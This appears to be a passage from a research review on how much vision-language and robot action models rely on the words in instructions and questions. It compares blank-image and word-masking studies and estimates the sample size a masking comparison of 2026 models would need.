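Not all current robot models rely on nouns as the path-ranking models do. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff (2026) found that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 reacted strongly to changed direction words but little to the names of absent objects. Other models hardly react to any change. In *Colosseum V2*, an older design called ACT lost less than 1% on reworded instructions, and the researchers suspect that it ignores language. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) considers a second explanation for a similarly small drop in OpenVLA-OFT, that the model handles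 new wording well.

The broadest evidence on model size comes from withholding images. *CHIMERA* (Chi, Hou et al., 2025) tested 15 open models with 3 to 90 billion parameters on diagrams from Wikipedia. The researchers replaced the diagrams with blank images and asked the models to identify things in the originals, such as which color stands for a television channel. Many answers were still right, even though the researchers had already discarded diagrams for which Gemini could answer such questions without the image. Larger models did slightly worse with blank images, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored below the 3B version, so larger models seem to rely a little less on patterns in the text.

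Chi and colleagues conclude in one passage that larger models rely less on remembered facts, but in another that they rely on them more. They measure this reliance by how much worse a model does at identifying things in a diagram than at three tasks where general knowledge helps more. With the three tasks averaged, the gap for Qwen2.5-VL is 1.7 points at 3B, 0.7 at 7B, 1.6 at 32B and 0.9 at 72B. For LLaVA-1.6 it is 11.9 points at 7B, 15.2 at 13B and 5.6 at 34B. The largest model in each family has a smaller gap than the smallest, but the gap doesn't shrink steadily with size. The larger Qwen models also score about 95% on the three tasks, which leaves little room for a gap. Identifying things in a diagram may also be harder than the researchers assumed.

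Comparisons of newer models have changed questions in other ways. Singla and colleagues wrote new questions from the images, and accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.0% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 49.8% to 10.0% for Phi-4 Multimodal. Phi-4 Multimodal had the larger drop in both absolute and relative terms, but the new questions may simply have been harder. *Evaluating VQA in Vision Language Models using Cooperative Principles* (2026) adds attributes and relations to questions for four models but doesn't remove any. *From Vision to Language* (2026) comes closer to removing words by blocking a model's internal access to words of one type. Nouns were consistently among the types with the largest effect. But the study measures changes in the probability of an answer, not accuracy, and requires access to the model's internals.

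Adeyemi and colleagues removed words by part of speech in a test without images, and some models wrote longer answers as a result. When function words were missing, GPT-4o's answers stayed about the same length, while GPT-5.4 used 18 more tokens on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 13 more. A limit on answer length could therefore penalize some models more than others in a masking test.

No published study seems to have compared the leading models of 2026 by removing attributes, relations or nouns from questions about images. The test would need only the models' answers, so it could include closed models. If masking changes whether each model answers correctly on 10% of questions, and these changes are independent between models, detecting a 2-point difference between two models' accuracy drops would take about 4,000 questions (for 80% power at the 5% significance level). If masking changes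 the result on 30% of questions, it would take about 12,000.
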